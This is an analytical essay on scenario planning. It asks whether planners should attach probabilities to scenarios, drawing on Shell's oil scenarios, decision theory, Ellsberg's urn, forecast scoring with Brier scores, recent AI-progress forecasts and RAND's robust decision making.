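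A future can be likely even if nobody can explain it. If cases of some illness have fallen every year for thirty years and no doctor knows why, another fall next year is probable enough to clear any reasonable threshold. The long record is decent evidence that this can happen, and another fall would surprise nobody, though a sudden rise might.

Accounts of plausibility that require a story or a mechanism have trouble with the illness, because there is no story to tell about it and a panel like the one in Arizona would have had no mechanism to check. Planners who insist on a causal explanation for every scenario could leave out the most likely one. It would be better to include it and admit that the cause is unknown.

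### Whether people hear a difference

In 2014 Rafael Ramírez and Cynthia Selin traced the history of the words "plausibility" and "probability" and argued that planners should stop treating them as an either/or choice. In Eidinow and Ramírez's summary, "plausibility" in 1558 meant a disposition to approve, and later the appearance of being believable. "Probability" began to separate from it at the end of the seventeenth century and became mathematical in the eighteenth. Then Thomas Bayes's work brought degrees of belief into probability, which made the two harder to distinguish again.

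Ramírez and Selin connected the modern debate over plausibility and probability to wider disagreements among planners about whether scenario work should be quantitative, whether it can approach prediction, and whether it is an art or a science. They wanted planners to combine plausibility and probability in more varied ways. This is sensible advice about method, but it doesn't settle whether plausibility is a kind of probability, because planners can combine the two either way. Derbyshire took a firmer position in 2017, holding that Shackle's arguments could settle the debate in favour of plausibility.

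By 2025 Derbyshire and four co-authors doubted that the word "plausible" has the effect planners want. Planners using the Shell method typically ask for the two most extreme outcomes that are still plausible, hoping that the word will lead people to consider more extreme outcomes than "probable" would. The team tested this with 264 graduates recruited online. Each participant studied diagrams of the causes of COVID-19 deaths in England and of British house prices, along with the current figures, then gave a high and a low value for a date six months or a year ahead. The team asked some participants for "probable" values, some for "plausible" values and some for "surprising" ones.

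For house prices, the gap between the high and low values averaged roughly £76,000 with "probable", £91,000 with "plausible" and £193,000 with "surprising". For deaths, the gap was again widest with "surprising", though a few very large estimates probably account for much of it. The difference between "plausible" and "probable" was statistically significant for house prices but not for deaths.

The paper's abstract reports no significant difference between the two words, which is a little too strong. The "plausible" range was wider on average for both topics, as the team had predicted. The team chose its sample size to detect medium-sized effects, so the experiment could easily have missed a small one. The experiment does support the conclusion that "plausible" widened people's estimates far less than "surprising" did.

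At the end, participants completed a questionnaire about what the words meant. In the "plausible" group, answers about whether an outcome had coherent causes, a compelling story and nothing to block it tended to cluster together. Answers about whether it was likely and had strong evidence behind it formed a separate cluster. The "probable" group also separated the two ideas, though they grouped "has happened many times before" with plausibility. Only the "surprising" group did not separate them, and its members were describing what a surprise is, so they had little reason to distinguish between kinds of unsurprising outcome.

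People seem to know that "plausible" and "probable" mean different things, even though they give fairly similar numbers for both. The study may have been a hard test for "plausible", because the instructions left out the word "extreme", which planners normally use with it. The participants were also non-experts who worked alone for about twenty minutes, whereas a real scenario exercise can take a group several days.

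## The scenario planners' case against probabilities

Planners have five main reasons for leaving probabilities off their scenarios. Four appear in Millett's summary of the debate: managers would plan only for the most likely future, teams can't agree on the numbers, the numbers look more precise than they are, and forecasts miss sudden breaks with the past. The fifth is that publishing a scenario can change its chance of coming true.

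Some of these reasons are that no probability exists for such futures, or that nobody could know it. Others are that giving people probabilities does harm, and these would apply even if the probabilities were good. Researchers can test a claim of harm by giving probabilities to some managers and not to others, then comparing what they do. No experiment could show that a probability doesn't exist, so that claim has to rest on argument.

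### Managers will plan for one future

According to the argument about attention, planners should not assign probabilities to their scenarios. If they call one scenario the most likely, managers will treat it as the forecast and plan for it alone. The organisation will then be unprepared for the other scenarios, which may hold the greatest dangers or opportunities.

In *The Art of the Long View*, Peter Schwartz describes how Shell's planners asked in the 1980s what could make the price of oil fall. One answer was the collapse of the Soviet Union. European countries were limiting their imports of Soviet energy for political reasons, which kept prices high enough to justify some expensive wells. A collapse might end those limits. The planners didn't think this very likely, but Shell invested in fewer expensive wells anyway and spent more on making extraction cheaper.

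Assigning probabilities would not necessarily have been an obstacle. Suppose a well would earn $100 million if the Soviet Union survived and lose $400 million if it collapsed. With a 25% chance of collapse, survival is three times as likely, but the well loses $25 million on average (0.75 × 100 − 0.25 × 400). A manager who considered only the most likely scenario would drill a well that they would have rejected if they had used both probabilities. The objection therefore applies much more to labeling one scenario "most likely" than to giving probabilities for all of them. Planners can reply that busy managers will look only at the most likely scenario even when given the full set of probabilities, which is possible but is a claim about how managers behave.

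Millett replies that managers don't treat unweighted scenarios equally either. In Millett's experience of more than 100 projects, teams and executives come to favour the scenarios they find "most interesting", which tend to reflect the company's culture and wishful thinking. Assigning probabilities makes them look at likely scenarios they would rather ignore.

A case from NASA supports Millett. Chermack, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty*, summarise a study of the agency's Johnson Space Center, where a new director asked for a twenty-year strategy in 2005. A team picked from outside the leadership wrote three plausible futures. In one of them, the centre linked NASA with commercial and international partners. Many leaders thought commercial human spaceflight was unrealistic. At a retreat in 2006 they rejected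 the team's futures and wrote their own, which kept to the centre's traditional assumptions. (SpaceX, a private company, has been flying NASA astronauts since 2020.)

Probabilities might not have changed the leaders' minds, since they could have given commercial spaceflight a 2% chance. But then someone could have asked why the estimate was so low. The rejected scenarios did some good even without numbers, because the idea of working with partners gradually caught on and led to alliances with industry.

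Companies that report to investors have a further reason to prefer some futures to others. Chermack and colleagues also describe a study of 24 major Australian companies, whose climate scenarios used such varied temperatures and data that the companies had plenty of room to pick favourable ones. Managers can evidently fix on one future without probabilities, and experiments are needed to find out whether probabilities make this worse.

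### Teams will not agree

Many planners value scenario work partly because it brings together the people who will later carry out the plan. According to Millett, they have found that teams can agree on which scenarios are plausible but rarely on how probable each one is. If that is right, asking for probabilities starts an argument and makes the team less united.

Agreement that a scenario is plausible can hide important disagreements about how likely it is. Suppose two directors both find it plausible that a new competitor will appear, but one puts the chance at 10% and the other at 60%. If a £3 million precaution would save £10 million should the competitor appear, it is worth buying only when the chance is above 30%, so the directors will disagree as soon as someone proposes it. They might as well find out while they are still discussing the scenario, when one of them can explain what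 the other has missed. Millett similarly argues that people who have to give a probability also have to explain it, which exposes assumptions that a purely intuitive exercise can leave hidden.

Teams don't always agree about plausibility, either, as the disagreement between the NASA leaders and the scenario team shows. In *Decision making and planning under low levels of predictability*, Wright and Goodwin mention exercises at a large British defence company where participants sometimes proposed meteor strikes or an invasion by extra-terrestrials. They ask how anyone can decide whether such events are plausible.

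Still, the planners are right that debating probabilities can waste time. If one director says 40% and the other says 60%, both would buy the precaution, so an afternoon spent narrowing the gap would be wasted. A team can avoid most of this debate by writing the scenarios first and asking for probabilities afterwards, which is one of the two uses Millett describes. It can also record both directors' numbers without resolving the disagreement. Neither approach requires the consensus that planners say is hard to reach.

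### Nobody knows the numbers

Scenario planners argue that they should give no probabilities at all, because a figure such as 37% looks like a measurement. Nobody has measured the chance that India and China will rival American technology by 2040, so readers who see "37%" will think the planners know more than they do. Planners also worry that numbers will distract managers from the story. This mattered at Shell, which, according to Harvard Business Review, brought in Wack, a former magazine editor, to win the attention of its most senior executives.

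The Oxford scenario planning approach, developed at the university's business school, is stricter and assigns no probabilities to scenarios. It uses them to explore how wider conditions that an organisation can't influence might transform its immediate business environment, such as its customers and suppliers. *Using Scenario Planning to Reshape Strategy* (Ramírez, Churchhouse and colleagues, 2017) justifies leaving out probabilities on the grounds that precise ones are impossible to assign when these conditions are turbulent and uncertain.

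That conclusion goes further than the premise. Even if planners can't give a precise probability, they can still give a rough one, such as "between 10% and 40%". Ramírez and colleagues seem to rely on rough judgements themselves. They define a plausible scenario as one that is neither too improbable nor too familiar, and nobody can tell whether a scenario is too improbable without some idea of how probable it is.

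Wright and Goodwin offer a better reason for distrusting probabilities. In their view, low predictability is a problem when nobody can produce well-calibrated probabilities, or when nobody can check their calibration. A wide range of outcomes is not a problem in itself. A company that knew oil had a 50% chance of costing $40 and a 50% chance of costing $120 could still work out which investment was better on average.

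Weather forecasters can become well calibrated because they soon learn whether it rained, but someone who estimates the chance of a global financial collapse gets hardly any practice. Wright and Goodwin cite a study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who collected about 28,000 predictions from about 280 experts on the political and economic futures of about 60 countries. The experts usually did no better than simple statistical models, and when they were wrong they tended to explain the error away, for instance by saying the event had almost happened.

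This is good evidence that experts' probabilities are often poor, but it doesn't show that experts have none. Tetlock himself continued to work with probabilities. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) point out that people can report how strongly they believe a one-off event, such as Greece leaving the eurozone, will happen, and that policy decisions rest on such beliefs. Friedman (2019), in *War and Chance*, argues that foreign policy officials often try to avoid reasoning about probabilities. But an official who recommends an intervention presumably thinks it has a fair chance of working, and keeping that estimate private doesn't make it more accurate.

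Leaving a future out can also be a kind of false precision. Wright and Goodwin observe that an organisation that fails to recognise a threat has in effect given it a probability of zero. Wack, who disliked forecasts, still wrote that decision makers in uncertain situations have a right to know just how uncertain they are. The objection to false precision is a sound reason not to publish a figure such as "37%", but it does little to justify saying nothing about likelihood.

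### Forecasts miss breaks with the past

Wack's own objection to forecasting was mainly that it misses sudden changes. Forecasters usually assume that tomorrow will be much like today. He thought forecasts were dangerous because they are often right, so managers come to rely on them and suffer when conditions change suddenly. If probabilities come from past trends, and those trends contain no sign of the next break, the probabilities will fail when managers most need them.

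Wack cited a Federal Reserve economist, Stephen McNees, who had examined the record since 1970 of the best-known American forecasters. They did quite well for more than half the period but made large errors on four occasions. In the summer of 1981, the median forecast of five prominent forecasters was that the American economy would grow by 2.1% in 1982, but it shrank by 1.8%. Wack also cited a range for future oil demand that a major oil company had published in 1978. By 1984, actual demand was far outside it.

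But "2.1% growth" is a single figure with no probability attached. A forecaster who had said "most likely about 2% growth, with a 25% chance of a recession" would have given managers a reason to prepare for one. The 1982 miss is therefore at least as good an argument for adding probabilities to forecasts as for abandoning forecasts. The oil company's range is harder for forecasters to defend, because a range is meant to allow for error and this one was much too narrow.

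The first premise is also doubtful. Napier Collyns, Wack's colleague, recalled that Wack called mechanical extrapolation, modelling and probability analysis all "an enemy to thinking", but these are different activities. Millett replies that subjective probabilities can draw on imagination and expert judgement as well as trends, and that planners who use them can also simulate disruptive events.

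Wack used the Ganges to show how a break in a trend can be foreseen. If heavy monsoon rain falls on the upper river, a flood will reach Rishikesh within two days, Allahabad three or four days later and Benares two days after that. The flood at Benares could not be predicted from the river's recent level there, but anyone who knew about the rain could put its chance close to 100%. Shell's planners reasoned about oil in much the same way. They saw that no major exporter had both ample reserves and a great need for more revenue, and they made a confident judgement of likelihood, against the trend, that the producers would eventually restrict supply.

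Scenarios can miss breaks too. Wright and Goodwin cite research in which participants kept choosing familiar economic uncertainties, such as exchange rates and interest rates, along with whatever was in the news. The usual method also requires a chain of causes leading from the present to each scenario, so it leaves out events with no visible cause, such as a large meteor strike. Wright's *The limits of forecasting methods in anticipating rare events* finds fundamental weaknesses in expert judgement, statistical forecasting and prediction markets, and concludes that scenario planning is also problematic.

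Wright and Goodwin propose that organisations draw up a separate list of surprises and then filter it by how likely and how serious each one seems. This is a sensible remedy, but it reintroduces likelihood. A company can imagine far more disasters than it can prepare for, so it needs a way to decide which to drop.

### Publication changes the odds

People who read about a possible future may act to bring it about or prevent it. In Wright and Goodwin's example, a forecast that a party will win an election could change how people vote and so turn out to be wrong. If publishing a scenario's probability affects what readers do, and the probability depends on what they do, there seems to be no fixed probability to publish.

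Shell was in this position in 1972. After seeing the scenarios, its management decided to warn the governments of the main oil-consuming countries, and the planners told them how a disruption would affect inflation and the balance of payments. If those governments had cut oil use sharply, the disruption might have been milder. The planners dealt with this problem by forecasting how the governments would respond, and by 1973 they had concluded that governments would react only after the event.

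A forecaster can often do the same with a published probability. Suppose a government will stockpile more fuel the higher the announced chance of a shortage, so that if a forecaster announces a probability *p*, the true probability becomes:

f(p) = 0.6 − 0.5p

If the forecaster announces 60%, the government stockpiles heavily and the true chance falls to 30%, so the forecast is wrong. If the forecaster announces 40%, the government stockpiles less and the true chance falls only to 40%, so the forecast is right. At least one forecast will match the chance it produces whenever the true chance changes continuously with the announced one.

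An accurate published probability may not exist if readers respond abruptly to it. Suppose the government does nothing when the announced chance of an event is 30% or less, which leaves the true chance at 60%, but takes emergency measures when the announced chance is higher, which cut the true chance to 10%. No single probability the forecaster could publish would be accurate, so the argument from reflexivity succeeds in this case. The forecaster can still say that the chance is 60% without emergency measures and 10% with them, which would probably be more useful to the government anyway.

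In practice the forecaster won't know the formula, so reflexivity does make good probabilities harder to produce. But it gives planners little reason to prefer scenarios without numbers, because those also change what people do. Shell's warnings to governments were mostly a story about what was coming. And a scenario that describes a bank run may panic the bank's depositors whether or not it includes a probability.

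### "Equally likely" and "no probability"

Planners who oppose probabilities give conflicting advice about what to do instead. Some of the planners Millett summarises want managers to consider all scenarios equally likely. Schwartz recommends scenarios of roughly equal probability in his guidelines. Wack's followers and the Oxford planners assign no probabilities at all.

These claims can't all be literally true, because "equally likely" is a statement of probability. Choosing scenarios of roughly equal probability takes even more estimation, since the planner has to accept a set with chances of 20%, 35% and 45% but reject one with chances of 2%, 8% and 90%. A planner who believes such estimates are impossible can't follow Schwartz's guideline.

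Wack's practice fits none of this advice very well. His team thought some of its 1972 scenarios far likelier than others, and in 1973 it added two "phantom" scenarios that it regarded as illusions. The oil disruption came five years late in one and fifteen years late in the other. The team used them to measure how much Shell would regret having prepared too early. An unlikely scenario can be useful in this way only if its readers know it is unlikely. Ramírez and Selin (2014), in *Plausibility and probability in scenario planning*, had good reason to reject an either/or choice between plausibility and probability.

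"Equally likely" works better as a rule that managers must plan for every scenario. Rolls-Royce adopted this rule with the Oxford approach. About 25 of its executives attended a three-day workshop in 2016 to write scenarios for 2040, and the company eventually reduced twelve scenarios to three. Every investment proposal then had to address how the investment would fare in all three, and management rejected any proposal that did not.

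Rolls-Royce could apply this rule without estimating any probabilities. The rule ensures that managers look at each scenario, but it doesn't tell them what to do with a proposal that would make a large profit in two scenarios and a ruinous loss in the third. They could look for a robust policy, one that does acceptably well in all three. If there isn't one, or it costs too much, they will want to know how likely the third scenario is.

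## The forecasters' and decision theorists' case for probabilities

Suppose Rolls-Royce's managers approved a proposal that would make a large profit in two scenarios and a ruinous loss in the third. A decision theorist would say they had treated the third scenario as fairly unlikely, even if nobody had mentioned a probability. On this view, planners who leave out probabilities still rely on ones that nobody can see or challenge.

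### Choices that already weigh the future

A port has to choose between a £2 million sea wall and a higher one for £5 million. The higher wall would prevent £20 million of damage if the sea rose by more than a metre, and would otherwise make no difference. On average, the extra £3 million is worth spending only if the chance of such a rise is above 15%. Whichever wall the port builds, it will be acting as though the chance is either above or below 15%.

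Wheatcroft and colleagues point out that planners who decide not to publish a scenario because it seems unlikely have already made an assumption about likelihood, and ask how planners could make better use of that information. The climate scientist Stephen Schneider asked for probabilities on the IPCC's emissions scenarios for a related reason. He worried that readers would otherwise supply their own.

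Planners can reply that some choices are right whatever the probabilities. The statistician Leonard Savage imagined a businessman considering buying a property before a presidential election. If he would buy it whether the Democrat or the Republican won, he can go ahead without estimating either candidate's chances. Savage admitted that people can seldom settle a decision this way.

Choices depend on values as well as beliefs. The port's directors might build the higher wall because they think the sea will probably rise, or because they dread being blamed for a flood. They might also be following a rule that ignores likelihood, such as picking the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Someone who saw only the finished wall couldn't tell which reason they had.

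But port planners who ignored likelihood would also build against a tsunami and a meteor strike. So planners seem to rely on rough judgements of likelihood, as Shell's did when they pruned their scenarios, though that is much less than having a number for each scenario.

### Bets that lose whatever happens

In the 1920s, the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti separately used people's willingness to bet to measure how strongly they believed something. Ramsey measured a belief by how far a person would act on it, so someone who would bet at odds of 2 to 1 against has a degree of belief of 1/3. If a person's numbers break the rules of probability, a bookmaker can arrange a set of bets on which the person is certain to lose money overall.

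Suppose a planner gives scenario A a 30% chance and scenario B a 20% chance. The two can't both happen, but the planner gives "A or B" only 40%. If these are the planner's fair prices for tickets that pay £1, a bookmaker can do the following:

1. Sell the planner a ticket on A for 30p and a ticket on B for 20p.
2. Buy a ticket on "A or B" from the planner for 40p.

The planner has now paid 10p more than they received. If A happens, the planner collects £1 on the first ticket and owes £1 on the third. The same goes for B with the second ticket, and if neither happens, no ticket pays. The planner loses 10p in every case, and could have avoided this only by pricing "A or B" at 50p.

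Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* explains that a bookmaker can construct one against any prices that break the rules of probability. In 1955 John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved, roughly, that nobody can construct one against prices that obey the rules.

The threat of losing money is a weak reason to obey the rules, because planners can refuse to bet and may never meet a clever bookmaker. A generous bookmaker could also reverse the three bets and hand the planner a certain 10p. Ramsey and de Finetti gave a better reason, which is that the planner's beliefs are inconsistent. A ticket on A and a ticket on B together pay the same as a ticket on "A or B", yet the planner values the pair at 50p and the single ticket at 40p.

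The argument also assumes that the planner would buy or sell at the same price, which a cautious planner would not do. So it shows how exact degrees of belief must fit together, without showing that everyone must have them.

### From preferences to probabilities

Betting arguments assume that money measures what people value. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern did the reverse in their work on game theory, taking probabilities as given and working out from people's choices how much they valued each outcome. Savage derived both the probabilities and the values from preferences alone, as *On rereading Savage* (2021) explains.

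Savage's method begins with a simple choice. Offer a minister £100 if AI progress slows by 2030, or £100 if it speeds up. If she prefers the first offer, she presumably thinks a slowdown is more likely. Her choices must meet several conditions before anyone can safely draw that conclusion:

- She can rank any two gambles, and her rankings don't go round in a circle.
- She never prefers a gamble that does worse in some events and better in none.
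- Changing the size of the prize doesn't change which event she would bet on.
- If two gambles pay the same amount in some event, that amount doesn't affect which gamble she prefers.

The last condition is the sure-thing principle, which the businessman used. If the minister's choices meet all four conditions, her judgements of what is "more likely" will behave as probabilities should. To get a number, she could compare betting on a slowdown with betting on a wheel that has 100 equal slots. If she would rather stake the prize on a slowdown than on 60 of the slots, but would rather stake it on 70 slots than on a slowdown, her probability of a slowdown is between 60% and 70%. Savage added further conditions that make such comparisons precise enough to give a single number.

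The result applies to one-off events as well as repeated ones, so it challenges planners who say that unique futures have no probabilities. Shackle imagined two cricket captains rolling a die once to decide which team bats first. Australia would bat first on a one, and England on any other number. He thought the only meaningful answer to who would bat first was "We do not know." The American analyst Daniel Ellsberg replied in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* that he would bet on England and offer good odds.

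Savage's result shows that the minister's choices fit these numbers, not that she has them in her head. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* accepts that some other formula might fit the same choices and match her psychology better. A more serious difficulty is that many people's choices don't meet Savage's conditions.

### Ellsberg's urn

Ellsberg, who worked at RAND, published the best-known example in 1961. An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown mix. Someone will draw one ball, and each of these bets pays $100 if it wins:

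| Bet | Wins on | Winning balls |
|---|---|---|
| I | Red | 30 |
| II | Black | 0 to 60 |
| III | Red or yellow | 30 to 90 |
| IV | Black or yellow | 60 |

Many people prefer I to II and IV to III. If they had probabilities for the three colours, the first preference would mean that red is likelier than black:

P(red) > P(black)

The second would mean:

P(black) + P(yellow) > P(red) + P(yellow)

Yellow appears on both sides and cancels out, so black must be more likely than red. No set of probabilities fits both preferences. The two preferences also violate the sure-thing principle, because the two pairs of bets differ only in whether yellow pays.

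Ellsberg found that several thoughtful people, including Savage himself, wanted to keep these choices even after they saw the conflict. They told him that they cared about the quality of their information as well as the odds. Ellsberg called poor information ambiguity, and expected it to affect decisions about research and development, a new president or an unfamiliar opponent. Machina and Siniscalchi (2013), in *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion*, call it ubiquitous in the real world. The futures in most scenarios look more like the black balls, whose odds are unknown, than the red ones.

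People may also make these choices because they suspect that whoever is offering the bet has rigged the urn. That suspicion is reasonable when a stranger offers a bet, but it is a poor guide to planning for 2040. Some later experiments also found the pattern to be rarer than most researchers had assumed.

### Ranges in place of single numbers

If the choices are reasonable, the usual explanation replaces each exact probability with a set of probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares such a set to a committee whose members each have exact beliefs. In Ellsberg's example, every member gives red a probability of 1/3, but their probabilities for black range from 0 to 2/3. A cautious person might judge each bet by the lowest average payout any member expects from it. That is about $33 for I, nothing for II, $33 for III and $67 for IV, so this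 person would choose I over II and IV over III, as many people do.

Planners can end up with ranges even when they start with exact numbers. Suppose they give the green party a 60% chance of winning and higher gas prices a 70% chance, but have no idea how the two are connected. The chance of both could be as low as 30% or as high as 60%:

max(0, 0.6 + 0.7 − 1) ≤ P(both) ≤ min(0.6, 0.7)

A planner who multiplies the two and reports 42% has assumed that they are unrelated.

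Ranges have drawbacks too. The philosopher Adam Elga argued that they can lead people to turn down free money. Suppose a planner puts the chance of an oil shock at between 10% and 80%. One bet loses £10 if the shock happens and wins £15 if it doesn't. A second bet wins £15 if the shock happens and loses £10 if it doesn't. Anyone who takes both is certain to gain £5. But each bet loses money on average at one end of the planner's range, so the planner could reasonably turn down both. Someone with an exact probability would always accept at least one, and Elga's principle is that a rational person must do so. The philosopher Chandler replied that this principle is stronger than it needs to be, and that at least one way of choosing with ranges satisfies a slightly weaker version.

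The urn example is a good reason to doubt that every scenario needs an exact probability, but not to say nothing about likelihood. People who prefer bets I and IV do so because they know that red has a 1/3 chance and that black or yellow has a 2/3 chance. The port could often manage with a range too. If it put the chance of a metre's rise at 20% to 50%, it should build the higher wall, because the whole range is above 15%. A range of 5% to 40% wouldn't be enough to decide, but the directors would at least learn that they need better evidence or some other reason to choose.

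### Keeping score

In the 1980s Philip Tetlock noticed that eminent analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the Cold War was going. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, writes that this raised the question of what "expert" could mean. If analysts give probabilities, someone can later check whose were better.

The usual measure is the Brier score, after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. For an event that either happens or doesn't, it is the squared difference between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

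Brier score = (p − o)²

A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 1. (Some researchers use a version that runs from 0 to 2.) A forecaster's overall score is the average over many questions, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Exaggerating doesn't help. If a forecaster believes an event has probability *b* but announces *p*, the score the forecaster should expect is:

(p − b)² + b(1 − b)

Only the first part depends on what the forecaster announces, and it is smallest when *p* equals *b*. Forecasters who want a good score should therefore state exactly what they believe.

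From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, ran a tournament in which teams estimated the probabilities of possible world events. A team led by Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers won. Its best volunteers, whom the team called superforecasters, mostly stayed near the top from one year to the next, which would be unlikely if they had merely been lucky.

The planners' strongest reply is that most of the tournament's questions closed within a year, whereas scenario planners often look ahead ten or thirty years. But Tetlock has also scored judgements that experts made in 1988 and 1997 about the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. So experts may have some skill at long range, at least on matters that change slowly.

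Many long-range forecasts can't be scored yet. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) describes a 2022 tournament in which 169 forecasters spent four months on questions about catastrophes and human extinction. Some of the questions ran to 2100, so those forecasts won't be scored in most participants' lifetimes.

One way around the delay is to test the forecasters on other questions. Wheatcroft and colleagues describe Roger Cooke's method, in which experts also answer questions about past events whose outcomes they don't know, so that an analyst can check their calibration. Another way is to score short-term forecasts about early signs of a long-term scenario. Both methods assume that people who do well on these questions will also do well on the long-term ones.

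Probabilities are getting much cheaper to produce. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), a team of superforecasters takes weeks and costs thousands of dollars, but AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions. Scenarios mostly raise conditional questions, such as how a Democratic win would affect the chance of a stock market crash, and researchers still need to find out how well AI forecasters answer these.

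### What happened to forecasts about AI

AI progress has recently been hard to forecast. In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) scored 18 months of AI predictions, including Todd's own, in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less, and company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic.

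In August 2025 Todd forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, by the end of 2026. AI reached 94% by September 2026. Todd had also expected AI to score 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026, but it reached 53% a year early. The results for Todd's other three formal forecasts were within the predicted ranges or on course to be.

Two misses out of five needn't mean that the ranges were too narrow. Todd doesn't state their intended confidence level, but if each had an 80% chance of containing the answer, a well-calibrated forecaster would miss at least two of five about a quarter of the time. That calculation treats the five as unrelated, but they all depended on how fast AI was improving, so one wrong assumption could spoil several at once. For the same reason, a long list of people who all predicted progress that was too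 slow is weaker evidence than it looks.

Todd also gave AI a 7% chance of solving a major open maths problem by December 2027. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI's solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous problems that each carry a $1 million prize. By October, Todd notes, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd's Brier score on that question is (0.07 − 1)², or about 0.86, close to the worst possible score of 1. This is evidence against the 7% forecast, because a rival who had said 40% would have given the event almost six times the probability. It doesn't prove that the 7% was unreasonable, since things with a 7% chance do happen.

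A planner could fairly say that a minister who heard "7%" might have ignored the possibility, whereas an unweighted scenario would have kept it in view. But if planners had asked AI researchers to vet a scenario in which AI solved such a problem in 2026, the researchers would probably have rejected it as implausible. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 of them, the median forecast date was about 2054.

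The misses count against the forecasters, and against the assumption that people who predict elections and wars well will also predict AI well. They count much less against using probabilities, because we know from the numbers who was wrong, in which direction and by how much. Readers can also correct for the errors. Todd found, for example, that events that company leaders expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

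Other forecasters did better on the same subject. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares the median answers in a survey with the results. The median forecast for FrontierMath in 2025 was 40%, which was close to the result of 40.7% and higher than Todd's figure for the end of 2026. The median for Cybench, a test of hacking skill, was less accurate, at 20 percentage points too low.

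Scenarios without probabilities can also be checked if they contain dates and figures. *AI 2027*, a detailed storyline about very fast progress, had the leading AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026. Anthropic was then earning about $65 billion. But without a probability for the figure, readers can't tell how surprised its authors should be when it is wrong.

### Numbers that need explaining

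Todd traced the misses to two mistakes. The first was putting many forecasts halfway between the old trend in AI progress and the faster one that began in 2024. The second was failing to see that on these tests a rise from 2% to 4% is about as big a step as one from 10% to 20%. Todd corrected both by the end of 2025 and reports more accurate forecasts since then.

Millett expects this benefit when people have to defend a number. In Battelle's version of cross-impact analysis, experts took up to 24 trends or issues and listed two to four possible outcomes for each. An expert who thought cheap gas would hurt district heating had to say by how much, and a colleague could object. Millett adds that managers can compare the most likely scenario with the one they want, and see what would have to change to make the desired one more likely.

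Planners can reply that people will explain their reasoning without numbers, as Wack did when he set out every step from the rain to the flood in his account of the Ganges. Battelle's method may also require more numbers than anyone can defend, since 24 issues with three outcomes each produce nearly 5,000 possible effects of one outcome on another. Experts would presumably have to leave most of these at "no effect".

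A number doesn't guarantee an explanation, either. Only a few dozen people in the survey that Epoch AI reviewed gave reasons for their forecasts. Elga imagines a stranger pulling a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then asks how confident you should be that the next object will be toothpaste. Someone could answer "40%", but they would have no reasoning for anyone to examine.

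## Choosing a policy from unweighted scenarios

A minister may have to choose a policy without a probability she can defend. The choice is easy if one policy does best in every scenario, as it was for Savage's businessman. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, reports that decision theorists agree on this. The choice is hard when different policies do best in different scenarios.

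### Starting from the policy

Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues addressed this problem in *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers* (2004), during a dispute over whether the IPCC should give probabilities for future emissions. They call uncertainty deep when it extends to the models, the probabilities or the values behind a decision. AI policy can involve all three. Two ministers might disagree about whether AI research will speed up once AI does most of it, how likely a slowdown is, and how many lost jobs faster growth would justify.

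Analysts usually estimate how likely each future is, work out how well each policy would do on average, and recommend the best one. Lempert and colleagues accept that this has often worked very well, but they see two dangers when uncertainty is deep. The experts' probabilities may be poor, so that a government prepares for too few futures. Officials may also believe whichever experts give numbers that suit the officials' priorities. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, adds a third danger, that people who can't agree on the assumptions never choose a policy.

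*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) reports that an influenza pandemic topped the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but that the preparations did not allow for a disease like COVID-19, which people without symptoms could spread. The planners were right that a pandemic was a serious risk, but they prepared for one storyline instead of the whole class of pandemics. They could have made this mistake with or without probabilities.

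Lempert and colleagues suggest starting with the policies and asking where each one would go wrong. An analyst might run a climate model thousands of times with different inputs, separate the runs in which a policy did well from those in which it did badly, and look for what the bad runs had in common. If the policy failed mainly when the climate became more variable, officials could look for a cheap way to protect against that. An analyst making a prediction would instead use the runs to report how probable each temperature in 2100 is.

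### Robust decision making

Researchers at RAND, Kahn's old employer, developed robust decision making around 2000 to do this kind of assessment by computer. They look for a policy that is robust across a very large number of scenarios. *A General, Analytic Method for Generating Robust Strategies and Narrative Scenarios* describes a cycle in which analysts propose a policy, find the groups of futures in which it does badly, and weigh the tradeoffs of protecting against them.

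The philosophers Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, explain the method through a study that Robalino and Lempert published in 2000. It asked whether governments that tax carbon should also subsidise cleaner technology. The researchers worked roughly as follows:

1. They built a model in which many simulated energy users choose technologies. Those choices affect the economy, which in turn affects later choices.
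2. They picked three policies to compare: a tax, a subsidy, and both together.
3. They set a range for each input that the evidence couldn't settle. This allowed far too many combinations to run, so they used a search program to pick 1,611 that could stand in for the rest.
4. They found the five inputs that mattered most to the choice and varied them. In each scenario they measured every policy's regret, which is how much worse it did than the best policy for that scenario.
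5. They mapped which policy was better for different probabilities of severe climate damage and of an economy that breaks textbook assumptions about learning and returns to scale. Using both instruments was better than the tax alone when both probabilities were moderate or large.
6. They searched the full range of inputs for futures that would overturn this result. When analysts find such futures, they can revise the policies and start again.

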